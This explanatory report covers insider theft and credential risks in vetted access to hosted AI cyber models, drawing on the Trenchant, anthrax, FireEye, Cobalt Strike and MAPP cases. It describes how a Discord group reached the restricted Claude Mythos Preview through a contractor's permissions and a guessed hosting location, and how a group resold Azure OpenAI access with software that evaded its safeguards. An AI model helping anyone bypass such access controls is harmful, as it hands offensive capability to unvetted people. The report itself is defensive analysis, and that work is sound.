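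In March 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that may include some from Trenchant. In February 2025, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of the kit. By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on fake financial websites, where it stole cryptocurrency. Google could not establish how the kit had spread and did not name Trenchant.

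*Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. If they are right, Williams is an obvious possible source of the leak, but the connection is unproven. The public court filings identify the stolen tools only as Items 1 to 8, so nobody outside the case can compare them with Coruna. Coruna works on iPhone software released up to December 2023, which fits the period of the thefts but would also fit other leaks.

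### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. For years, investigators focused on Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher whom the attorney general publicly called a "person of interest". In 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million. The Justice Department then cleared him, partly because laboratory access records showed he had no access to the anthrax in the letters.

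The FBI came to suspect Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, of carrying out the 2001 anthrax attacks. He died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court ever tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that Ivins had carried out the attacks alone.

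Much of the scientific case rested on a flask of spores called RMR-1029, which Ivins had made and looked after. The spores in the letters included several unusual genetic variants. The FBI searched for these variants in more than a thousand samples from laboratories that held this strain of anthrax, and traced the samples with all of the variants back to the flask. More than 100 people had access to its contents, and investigators said they had ruled out everyone except Ivins. They also pointed to long nights he had spent alone in the laboratory before the mailings, and accused him of handing in a misleading sample.

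At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work. It concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with the flask as a source, but the link was weaker than the Justice Department had suggested, because the same variants might have arisen separately in another culture and the FBI had not fully explored that possibility. If the spores in the letters did come from the flask, they had gone through at least one more round of growth after leaving it. The committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI replied that its case had always depended on the evidence as a whole.

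Some of the other evidence also has problems. In 2011 ProPublica, McClatchy and PBS *Frontline* reported that Ivins had provided four sets of samples between 2002 and 2004, twice as many as the FBI had disclosed, which weakens the claim that he was hiding something. The official conclusion may well be correct, but the tests of safeguards below have to assume that it is.

Ivins, like Williams, was involved in the search for the culprit. As one of the Army's anthrax experts, he examined powder from one of the letters and advised the investigators. When something specialized is stolen, the organization naturally asks for help from the people who understand it best, and the thief may be one of them.

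### What the federal check covers

The government did not screen individual anthrax researchers in this way in 2001. A 2002 law created the security risk assessment, which the FBI carries out on everyone who needs access to select agents. This assessment is separate from the registration and inspection of the laboratory.

In the assessment, the FBI checks a person's identity and fingerprints against government databases for legal bars to access. These include a serious criminal conviction or pending charge, flight from justice, unlawful drug use, unlawful presence in the country, a dishonorable discharge, and citizenship of a country the US lists as a sponsor of terrorism (permanent residents are exempt). The FBI also looks for suspected links to terrorism or to a foreign intelligence service. Mental illness counts only if a court or similar authority has found the person mentally incompetent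 or committed them to an institution. An approval lasts at most three years.

Ivins would almost certainly have passed the assessments if they had existed in 2001. He had no disqualifying conviction and had received his psychiatric treatment as an outpatient. He kept working with anthrax for years after the assessments began in 2003.

A panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff later got court permission to study Ivins's sealed medical records. Its report, released in 2011, described a long history of mental illness and secret crimes, including break-ins at sorority houses. The panel thought this history should have kept him from getting a clearance, and that the Army could have found enough of it to deny him one by following up on records he had given it permission to see. The panel had the benefit of hindsight, which makes warning signs easier to spot, but its point about the unread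 records holds whether or not he mailed the letters.

In 2012 the government added requirements for the most dangerous select agents, called Tier 1, which include anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. A laboratory must now assess each person's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing it afterwards. Staff must have a way to report problems, their own or a colleague's, that could make access unsafe. Outside normal hours, only people specifically approved by the laboratory's responsible official may enter. The rules give laboratories considerable freedom in judging suitability, so two laboratories could reach different conclusions about the same person.

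### How the remedies would have worked in the two cases

A background check would have counted in Williams's favor, because he had worked for an allied intelligence agency. It could not have found his crime, because he joined the company in 2016 and first contacted the Russian broker in about 2022. The Ivins case is a better argument for background checks, provided that someone reads the medical records. But checking medical records may lead employees to stop seeing a psychiatrist if they think it could end their careers.

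Continuing review would have had more evidence to consider, but that evidence was ambiguous. Williams told the court that he had first felt symptoms of depression and anxiety in early 2020, and his wife wrote that she had urged him to step back from work. But exhaustion is common among managers, and very few of them sell exploits to Russia, so a reviewer who withdrew access because of such signs would mostly punish honest people. Prosecutors also counted about $1.3 million of luxury spending, including the deposit on a $1.5 million house, but his job had paid him more than $2.25 million over the same years. An auditor might have questioned the spending and accepted his salary as the explanation.

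It is also unclear who would have reviewed him, since peer reporting at Trenchant would have required employees to report the head of their company. Peer reporting had a better chance of identifying Ivins, because he had described paranoid thoughts in emails to a former colleague in 2000. But in 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a national personnel reliability program, partly because there was little evidence that such programs could predict who would become dangerous.

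A two-person rule requires a second authorized person to be present or to approve an action. Such a rule would have ended Ivins's nights alone in the laboratory. A companion might still have noticed nothing, because preparing spores was part of his job, but he would have had to fool that person repeatedly or work somewhere else. At Trenchant, requiring someone else to approve every transfer off the secure network would have been the most direct obstacle to Williams. The approver would have had to be someone he could not overrule, which after his promotion probably meant someone outside Trenchant. Two-person rules take a lot of staff time, which is the main argument for limiting them to the few actions that could do the most damage.

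Even a short list of users would have included both men, because Ivins looked after the flask and Williams ran the company. A short list does make an investigation easier, as the FBI's work through more than 100 people with access to the flask suggests. It also puts fewer innocent people under suspicion.

Logs of individual use would have helped with that too, if somebody had checked them early and the suspect had not controlled them. Access records helped clear Hatfill, but only after years of public suspicion. If the fired Trenchant developer was telling the truth about his access, the company's permission records should have counted strongly in his favor. Entry records at the Army laboratory showed Ivins's late hours, but nobody seems to have asked about them until after the attacks. Williams could read the logs that might have exposed him, and he oversaw the people who would have examined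 them. Logs are therefore useful only if someone outside the user's chain of command reads them.

### What carries over to hosted AI

An insider at a partner with hosted access can lend someone a login, type in requests for them, or pass on outputs such as finished exploits, but cannot copy the model itself.

Hosting gives little protection against the theft of outputs. An approved tester can steal an exploit that the model wrote, much as Williams stole Trenchant's code. A tester with a capable model could also try to produce an exploit to a buyer's order, whereas Williams was limited to what Trenchant had already built.

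Stolen access is easier to deal with than stolen code because the provider can cut it off. One of Williams's contracts with the Russian broker included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month, because an exploit can stop working when the software's maker fixes the flaw. An insider with access to a hosted model could offer similar support, but only until the provider closed the account. The buyer would keep the exploits already delivered, but the insider could no longer use the model to update them.

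Logging benefits more from hosting than the other remedies do, because the provider can keep a record of prompts and outputs that even the partner's most senior administrator cannot edit. If Trenchant's tools had come from a hosted model, the FBI could have taken the leaked code to the provider and asked which account had generated it. In the actual case, ten months passed between the warning to Trenchant and the confession. The search could still fail, because Williams removed details that pointed to him or his company from the code, and an insider could rewrite an exploit more thoroughly.

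This advantage disappears under zero data retention. The partner's own logs are then the main evidence, and a partner's general manager may control them. Shared API keys cause a similar but smaller problem because they can identify the organization that made a request but not the employee. A provider that wants to catch insiders should require individual logins and keep records at least for the tiers that allow exploit development. Keeping records is a real drawback for some partners, who have good reasons to keep their work confidential.

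An insider who plans to sell results can send requests that look just like an honest tester's, so the provider will struggle to spot him before anything leaks, even with full records. The provider can look for work outside the agreed scope or at odd hours, but a patient insider would steal the results of his ordinary assignments.

A two-person rule would be easier to run on a hosted model than in a laboratory. The provider's software could hold a request for the most severe techniques until a second named person at the partner approved it. Approving every step would be impractical when an AI agent makes thousands of requests, so the second person should probably approve the whole job, including its targets and time limits. The approver should not report to the person making the request. For work on a client's systems, the client could be the approver.

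Limits on the number of users provide modest benefits here too. Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 restrict how many people have access at one time, but as staff leave and administrators replace them, the total over several years may be much larger. A partner should promptly remove departing employees' access and keep a dated list of everyone who has had it, so that a later investigation can include former users.

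The provider has less influence over background checks and continuing review because the partner does both. The periodic access reviews that OpenAI expects in its biology program are closer to the Tier 1 approach than a single check at hiring is. However, reviewing who still needs access is much narrower than reviewing whether someone is still fit to have it.

Careless sharing of access is the easiest insider problem to reduce with technical controls. A physical security key is inconvenient to lend, and a short-lived token is hardly worth sharing because it soon expires. These controls are harder to enforce when contractors use their own accounts and devices. They also don't protect a working exploit saved in a shared folder, so the partner has to restrict who can open the folder and delete the exploit when the job is done.

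## Break-ins and stolen credentials at partners

An outsider who could not pass a provider's checks can steal access from someone who passed them. The credentials for a hosted model are scattered across partners' laptops, servers and cloud accounts, none of which the provider runs.

A few careless partners can account for most of the risk. Suppose a program has 200 partners. Each year, 190 of them each have a 0.1 percent chance of a break-in that exposes the capability, and the other 10 each have a 5 percent chance. If the break-ins are independent, the program has about a 50 percent chance of at least one a year. Making the 190 careful partners perfectly secure would lower this only to 40 percent, while bringing the 10 careless ones up to the others' standard would lower it to about 18 percent. Real attackers may succeed more often than this because they can look for the weak partners.

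### Ways in through clouds and contractors

A partner in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can reach the models directly through Anthropic, through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, or through some third-party coding tools. Each route has its own administrators and logins. Anthropic says a partner can link up to 10 Amazon accounts or Google Cloud projects. Anyone who takes over one of them may also get the partner's reduced safeguards.

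Some platforms also make it harder to limit access to a few people. On Anthropic's developer console, an administrator assigns the program to particular workspaces, compartments with their own users and credentials. Anthropic explained in October 2026 that on its platform within Amazon Web Services (AWS), approved access applies to every workspace in the linked account. An intruder in a forgotten workspace there could have the same access as the partner's own testers.

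Another problem with the Amazon route, according to Sonrai Security's *3 Prerequisites to Adopting Claude Platform on AWS*, is that customers can use fixed API keys, managed by AWS, instead of short-lived credentials. A thief who breaks into the AWS account may therefore find a long-lived key to the model. Sonrai recommends listing the identities that may use a workspace, so that anyone not on the list gets an error, even an administrator with full rights over the account.

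Partners also hire outside testers. Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply for its own access. This is safer than lending it a login because the firm then has to pass the checks and meet the security requirements itself.

Vetting partners does nothing about the provider's own contractors and software suppliers. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, October 2026) describes a report that AI agents had reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Access to business systems is not the same as access to a restricted model, but six months earlier a group of hobbyists had apparently reached a restricted model through a contractor.

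### The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 21, 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement and used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the person's account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

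The forum was a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which reproduces part of Bloomberg's story, explains how they got in. One of them had done contract work for a company that evaluated Anthropic's models, which gave that person permission to use some of Anthropic's models and evaluation software. The group then guessed where Anthropic was hosting Mythos, using details of Anthropic's earlier practice that had come out in a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with several AI developers on training.

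Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* argued that the episode shows the danger of relying on vendor environments, rather than technical controls, to restrict a model.

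Bloomberg's source said that the group wanted to play with new models, did not want to do damage, and had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. According to the source, members had given Mythos no prompts about cybersecurity, partly to avoid detection, and had used it for tasks such as building simple websites. The claim of harmless use is plausible, since people who broke in out of curiosity would want to keep their access, but someone close to the group has an obvious reason to play down what it did. Anthropic could check the claim only if it or the vendor had kept records of the prompts.

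Bloomberg withheld the contractor's name for security reasons. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Bloomberg reported that the group still had access when the story appeared. Bloomberg did not report when that access ended. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg asked, or whether anyone else had used the same route. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation.

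A server should check whether the account making a request has permission for that particular model, so that knowing the model's location is not enough to use it. The reports suggest that this check was missing or too broad, because a contractor's permission for other models seems to have worked for Mythos as well. If so, the most useful repair was probably to give each contractor access only to a named list of models. Keeping the location secret would have been a poor substitute. Anthropic had already revealed that Mythos existed by leaving details of it in a publicly accessible database.

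David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was "bound to happen". He reasoned that thousands of people probably had access across the roughly 40 companies in the program, and that each added company made a leak more likely. His reasoning is right in general but fits this case badly, because nothing in the reports suggests that the leak came from a Glasswing partner, and a program with only one partner could have leaked in the same way.

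Lindner also concluded that if a random Discord group could breach the model, China must already have done so. The suspicion is reasonable because state hackers are better equipped than hobbyists, but he offered no direct evidence for it.

### The theft of FireEye's tools

A partner with excellent security can still lose what it holds. In 2020 FireEye was among the best-known security companies in the United States, and governments and large companies hired it to investigate break-ins. On December 8 its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, announced that hackers had stolen its red team's tools and that he thought a government was behind the theft.

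Five days later FireEye explained how the hackers had been breaking into organizations around the world. They had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' program for managing networks. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, although the hackers went on to break into far fewer of them. The US government later attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service. However carefully FireEye checked its own systems, it could not see the ones SolarWinds used to build its software.

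FireEye discovered the intrusion through a fairly small slip by the hackers, who had stolen an employee's login and registered a second phone to the account so they could approve their own sign-ins. The new phone set off an alert, and when a security staff member asked the employee about it, the employee said it wasn't theirs.

With the announcement, FireEye published more than 300 detection rules that security products could use to recognize the stolen tools, and listed the 16 known vulnerabilities the tools relied on so that other organizations could patch them. FireEye said that none of the tools used a flaw that was still secret and that it had seen no sign of anyone using them. It did not know whether the thieves meant to use the tools or publish them. The rules made FireEye's own tools easier to spot in future tests, but made the stolen copies much less useful.

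This response worked as well as it did because FireEye knew what the hackers had taken and the tools were a fixed set of files. But a thief with a stolen login to a hosted model can ask for a different exploit each time until the provider closes the account, and nobody can write a detection rule for an exploit that the model has not written yet. If a thief instead takes finished exploits from a partner's disk, publishing detection rules should still help, provided the partner kept a list of them. Publishing the rules is riskier when software makers have not yet fixed the flaws, since other attackers can learn from a rule where to look.

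### Resale

People who steal access to a model often sell it. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had collected customers' API keys for its Azure OpenAI service, which hosts OpenAI's models. Microsoft said the group had found exposed credentials on public websites, built software that got around the service's safeguards, and sold access to others, who used it to make harmful images without having to break in themselves.

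On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI agents. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold model access, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

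The warning is good evidence that attackers buy model access, but weaker evidence that they can buy access from a vetted program, because ordinary accounts are far more numerous and easier to steal. Still, a vetted account should be worth more to an attacker because the model refuses fewer requests, so providers should expect thieves to target these accounts.

Sign-in controls don't stop a partner or a partner's employee from reselling access by forwarding buyers' requests through their own account, so the provider has to detect the reselling from the traffic.

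### What each defense blocks

To exploit a partner's access, a thief has to get a credential, use it before it expires, send requests that the provider will accept, and take the results.

Phishing-resistant sign-in makes credentials harder to steal. Ordinary multi-factor authentication often asks for a password and then a code from a phone. A thief can build a fake login page that collects both and passes them to the real site within seconds. With phishing-resistant sign-in, the user's device holds a secret cryptographic key that works only with the real site's address. At each login, the site sends a new random challenge and the device signs it with the key. On a fake page the address is wrong, so the thief receives nothing that the real site will accept. This method does not protect against malware that copies a session after the user has logged in. It also would not have stopped the contractor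 in the Mythos case, who already had a working login.

A hardware key closes a gap in this arrangement. Many people store the secret as a passkey that syncs between their devices, and a thief who takes over the syncing account may get the passkey too. A hardware key keeps the secret in a small physical device that never releases it. The user taps the key against a phone or plugs it into a laptop, as the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, describes. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* adds that OpenAI's version disables weaker fallback methods of logging in. Yubico sells the keys, but disabling the fallbacks makes sense, because a thief who cannot defeat the key will try whatever method remains for people who have lost theirs. A partner also has to control who can add a new key to an account, as the phone that FireEye's hackers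 registered shows.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. Programs that call a model without a person present have traditionally used a fixed API key, and copies of it tend to end up in code, logs and backups. A seven-day key stolen at a random point before it expires will work for another three and a half days on average, which is long enough for an AI agent to do a great deal. A 10-minute token will work for another five minutes on average, about a thousandth as long.

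Anthropic's replacement for API keys, which issues such tokens, became generally available on June 17, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), each automated program can have its own identity and permissions, and the audit log records its requests separately. After a theft, the partner can then see which program's identity the thief used and shut off only that one. But a thief who controls the computer that requests the tokens can keep requesting new ones.

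Requiring staff to use controlled devices makes it harder for a thief to steal a live session or the means of getting new tokens. An organization that manages its staff's computers can install security updates, remove malware and lock a lost laptop, none of which it can easily do on a contractor's home computer. The requirement works best if the sign-in system refuses any device the organization does not manage. Otherwise an employee can ignore the policy and log in from an unmanaged one.

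If a provider accepts requests only from registered IP addresses, as OpenAI does by default for GPT-6 Cyber, a thief can't use a stolen credential from his own computer. Anthropic offers this restriction as an option on its Enterprise plans and checks the address of every logged-in request, according to its *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting*. A thief who is already inside the partner's network can get around the check by sending requests from there.

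Limits on outbound traffic address this last case. The partner lists the outside addresses that its computers may contact and blocks the rest, so an intruder has trouble controlling malware from outside or sending out stolen exploits. In Anthropic's desktop application for government customers, a single list also controls which addresses the model's tools can reach. The SolarWinds campaign provides good evidence for this defense. In 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that blocking all outgoing connections from the servers that ran Orion would have neutralized the malicious code, and that some organizations had avoided further harm by doing so. It also warned that such a block was not practical everywhere. Blocking is especially difficult for a penetration-testing firm because its work consists of connecting to other people's systems. The firm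 would probably have to add each client's addresses to the list and remove them after the test.

### Deadlines and the cost to automated work

Both companies tightened these requirements during 2026, after the Mythos incident. OpenAI initially accepted passkeys stored in software from individual members, while organizations could instead attest that their single sign-on was phishing-resistant. OpenAI then announced that individuals would need a hardware-backed passkey from September 1, though existing users had until October 1 to comply. Members who do not comply lose the special access but keep their ordinary ChatGPT accounts, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic set its requirements by tier when it launched its three tiers on October 6, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

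| Date in 2026 | Provider | Members affected | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | OpenAI | Individuals using the most capable cyber models | Stronger account security, with a security key or a software passkey |
| September 1 | OpenAI | Individuals | Hardware-backed passkey |
| October 6 | Anthropic | Defense Access | Multi-factor authentication of any kind; API keys that last no more than seven days |
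| October 6 | Anthropic | Red Team Access and Specialized Access | Phishing-resistant authentication; organization-controlled devices; limits on outbound traffic |
| December 15 | Anthropic | Defense Access | Phishing-resistant authentication; no API keys |

Anthropic's October requirements did not immediately apply to organizations that had already joined Project Glasswing or the older version of the Cyber Verification Program. These organizations kept their existing access and terms, including the security requirements, and move to the new tiers for newer models. This spares early partners a sudden interruption, but an attacker looking for weaker controls might do well to start with them.

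The new rules are hardest to follow for automated work. A hardware key needs a person to touch it, so an unattended overnight scan needs its own identity. An administrator has to connect the company's identity system to Anthropic's, create an account for the program, and write a rule that links the two. The program must fetch a new token whenever the old one expires. If it doesn't, its next request fails with an authentication error, as Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains, and an overnight test may stop after a few minutes.

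Most of this work is done only once. A firm with 20 automated jobs, each with its own seven-day key, has to replace keys about 1,040 times a year, so moving to tokens may well save it work. An independent researcher with a single script gains less and still has to do the set-up. Anthropic lets customers keep API keys for some jobs while they move others to tokens, which makes the change easier but leaves the remaining keys open to theft. On Defense Access, a workspace that still allows API keys after the December deadline will lose its special access until an administrator fixes the setting.

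## Copies and findings that leave the program

Both the model and its findings can leak from a vetted-access program. With hosted access, partners don't receive a copy of the model, but they still receive its findings, such as a list of unrepaired flaws or a working exploit.

Older vetting programs have lost control of both copies and findings. Since the mid-2010s, criminals have used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a penetration-testing tool that screened customers install on their own machines. The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies early details of software flaws, and at least one partner has leaked them.

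### How Fortra screens buyers of Cobalt Strike

Like Brute Ratel, Cobalt Strike imitates what a skilled attacker does after getting into a network. A tester plants a small program called a Beacon on a client's computer and controls it from a server. Strategic Cyber developed Cobalt Strike, which the US software company Fortra later bought. Because the product is meant to behave like advanced malware, a criminal who gets a copy can use it almost unchanged.

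Fortra screens every order and trial request for signs of deception. It considers the buyer's location and whether they have a plausible use for the tool, checks foreign requests against US lists of prohibited parties, and reports all export sales and trials to the US government. The trial version is worse at evading defenses. The licensed version puts a customer identifier in the files it generates, which can help link an attack to a particular license.

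Asking why an applicant needs a tool can expose an impostor who would pass an identity check. Strategic Cyber once received a request for a Cobalt Strike trial from a detective in a small-town police department, sent from the department's real domain. The company did not doubt the applicant's identity, but it refused because it could not see why such a department would need the tool. A few days later it got an oddly written reply from an account named "Minolta Copier". The address belonged to an internet-connected printer, and the company phoned the department to warn that someone had probably hacked it.

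After a sale, Fortra has to rely mostly on the contract. The November 2022 version of Fortra's *Software License and Services Agreement* makes customers responsible for installing the software on machines they own or control. It prohibits reverse engineering, getting around the license limits, and making copies other than an approved backup. Fortra may audit a customer no more than once a year. These terms give honest customers reasons to be careful, but they don't stop a thief who has the file from using it.

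### How criminals got cracked copies

A cracked copy of a program is one with its license controls disabled. Criminals steal older versions of Cobalt Strike and alter them, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023). Britain's National Crime Agency says criminals download pirated copies from illegal marketplaces and the dark web. The legal product comes with free training guides and videos, so criminals need little skill or money to use the pirated copies. MDSec, which makes a competing tool called Nighthawk, considers trial copies that run on a prospective buyer's own machines one of the most likely sources of leaks, and doesn't offer them.

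Security Affairs reported that Google researchers found 34 cracked versions of Cobalt Strike in 275 files in 2022. The versions ranged from a 2012 release to 4.7, the latest at the time. Bitdefender's *34 Cracked Versions of Cobalt Strike Hacking Tool Found in the Wild* quotes Greg Sinclair, a Google engineer, as saying that the copies were as powerful as the paid product but hard to upgrade. This gives defenders some advantage, because once they can recognize an old version, its users need a newer leak. Google published detection rules to help defenders recognize these versions. Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, also changed the product to block the methods that pirates had used to crack earlier versions.

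Microsoft linked ransomware families that used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries. The attacks delayed scans, laboratory results and chemotherapy, though Cobalt Strike may not have been used in every one. Microsoft also saw hackers acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies.

### The court order and the police operation

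Fortra could not cancel a cracked license, but a Beacon is of little use unless it can reach its control server. In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, an organization through which healthcare companies share security information, went to court to disrupt those servers. According to SecurityWeek, they sued 16 unidentified people and linked them in the complaint to the Conti, BlackCat and LockBit ransomware groups, the Evil Corp crime group, and brokers who sell access to hacked networks. The claims included copyright infringement, because the criminals had altered Fortra's and Microsoft's code.

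On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York issued an order that let the three organizations disrupt the servers. They could notify internet providers and national computer emergency teams, which helped take the servers offline. Microsoft expected the criminals to try to rebuild and said the action would have to continue.

Police joined in on a larger scale in June 2024, when a week-long operation led by the National Crime Agency targeted 690 instances of malicious Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 (86 percent) were offline. The agency and its partners had spent more than two and a half years preparing.

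Shortly before the second anniversary of the court order, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorized copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80 percent in two years. The partners had also seized more than 200 domains. On average, they took servers down within a week of detection in the United States and within two weeks worldwide.

The 80 percent figure covers only copies that somebody saw in use, not those sitting unused on criminals' disks. A criminal who hides a server better also drops out of the count. Fortra has a commercial interest in showing progress, and it gave the percentage without the underlying numbers.

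Outside data broadly support a decline but are messy. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) recorded a 68 percent fall in Cobalt Strike control servers in the first half of 2026, while control servers of all kinds fell by 30 percent. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* also found that Cobalt Strike's share of detected servers had fallen, but Recorded Future had expanded what it could detect over the same period. Cobalt Strike was still the most prominent tool of its kind in 2025, and it remained among the ten malware families submitted most often to Recorded Future in early 2026, according to the company's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026).

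Server counts can also change sharply within a month. In Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike*, one network had one Cobalt Strike server on December 1, 2025, 407 on December 15, and none on December 22.

In the Spamhaus data, the most common tool is now Sliver, which does much the same job as Cobalt Strike and is free and open-source. Fortra told ITPro that it had expected criminals to change their methods and that they had done so. The takedowns probably did make pirated Cobalt Strike less useful, but some of its users seem to have switched to a free alternative. The fall in pirated copies is therefore weak evidence of a fall in attacks.

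### What hosting prevents

A provider that hosts its model avoids most of Fortra's problem. Partners have no installer to crack, and the provider can close an account without asking 129 internet companies for help.

Someone could still steal the model's weights from the provider or a cloud company, but those are far fewer places to guard than every customer's computers. A provider also achieves less by keeping its own model from leaking as open-weight models improve, because anyone can download those, just as anyone can download Sliver.

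### The Microsoft Active Protections Program

Microsoft releases most of its security updates on the second Tuesday of the month, known as Patch Tuesday. An update repairs a flaw but also reveals it, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Defenders and attackers used to start this comparison at the same time. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program, or MAPP, has given security companies technical details in advance, and occasionally proof-of-concept code, which triggers a flaw to show that it is real. The companies use this material to build protections for customers who have not yet installed the update.

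To join, a company must sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell products that actively protect Microsoft's customers, and show that it can keep the data safe. Microsoft excludes companies that make attack tools, including penetration-testing products. AI providers cannot easily copy this rule because penetration testers are among the main customers for their less restricted models.

The only proven leak happened in 2012. On March 13, Microsoft released an update for a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Two days later, it learned of public code that used the flaw to crash machines. Wee (2012) wrote in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* that the details appeared to match what Microsoft had shared with its partners. SecurityWeek reported that the code also contained markers Microsoft's security team used internally. These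 markers meant that an outsider could not have produced the code simply by working backward from the update.

In May, Microsoft announced that it had removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security company, from the program for breaching its non-disclosure agreement (Wee, 2012, *MAPP Update*). Microsoft did not explain how the details got out or whether anyone at DPTech had leaked them deliberately. The damage was limited because the update was already available and Microsoft knew of no public code that could take over a computer.

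### The suspected leaks of 2021 and 2025

In early 2021, hackers broke into more than 60,000 Microsoft Exchange email systems. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it called Hafnium. Microsoft had shared details of a critical flaw with top-tier partners in February. A second, much larger wave of attacks began around February 28, before Microsoft released the patch on March 2. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that security firms found the second wave used tools similar to the proof-of-concept code Microsoft had sent to partners the week before.

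Microsoft investigated whether a partner had tipped off the hackers and focused on at least two Chinese companies, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. A Microsoft spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the company had seen no sign of an internal leak, Gizmodo reported. Nobody has publicly shown that a partner was responsible. The first attacks came in early January, before Microsoft told its partners anything, so at least one group had found the flaws some other way and could have shared them. The similar code is the best evidence for a leak, though two programs that attack the same flaw may well resemble each other.

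The suspicions returned in July 2025, when hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to attack organizations. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws and passes them to software makers, said Microsoft had notified partners of the flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7. He thought the "likeliest scenario" was that someone in the program had used the information to write the exploits, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*.

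The timing gives his theory some support. Microsoft saw the first attempts on July 7, a day before it released its first patch, so those attackers could not have learned of the flaws from it. But they might have found the flaws independently. The patch was also incomplete, which gave later attackers another way to learn of them. Microsoft did not name a partner this time either.

In July 2025, Microsoft nevertheless restricted what it shared with program partners in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, as a spokesman confirmed the following month (Bloomberg Tax, *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). These partners now get a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code (Paganini, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025). The restriction does not show that any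 of them leaked information, and it would make sense even if none had.

### Compelled disclosure

A partner that intends to keep its promises may still be legally required to give information to its government. Vetting for honesty does not prevent this, because an honest company obeys the law and a confidentiality agreement does not normally override a statute.

Since September 2021, a Chinese regulation has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. The rule applies to a product's own maker, so it does not clearly cover a security company that hears about a flaw in Microsoft's software. But according to TechCentral, a broader cybersecurity law requires companies to give access to their technology and assist with criminal and national security investigations. A former member of Microsoft's program also said people presume that many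 partners, in various countries, have at least informal ties with their state's security services.

No public evidence shows that any partner passed on Microsoft's details because a law required it. A leak from a Chinese partner could also have been voluntary, since experts told The Wire China (*Microsoft's Hacking Headache*, 2025) that Chinese security companies are more willing than others to get involved in offensive hacking.

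Microsoft now asks applicants to declare any duty to report vulnerabilities to third parties. It gives applicants with such a duty less information, and shares it with them later. The program's current tiers are below.

| Tier | Notice before Patch Tuesday | Open to companies with a mandatory reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Yes, without proof-of-concept code |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | No |
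| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | No |
| Validate | By invitation, no published period | No |

This rule is better than one based on nationality, such as the US Commerce Department's in June 2026, because it targets the legal duty that creates the risk. A government that learns of a flaw six hours before the public has much less time to exploit it than one that learns of it five days before. However, attackers can do more with those six hours as AI models get faster at turning a description of a flaw into an exploit.

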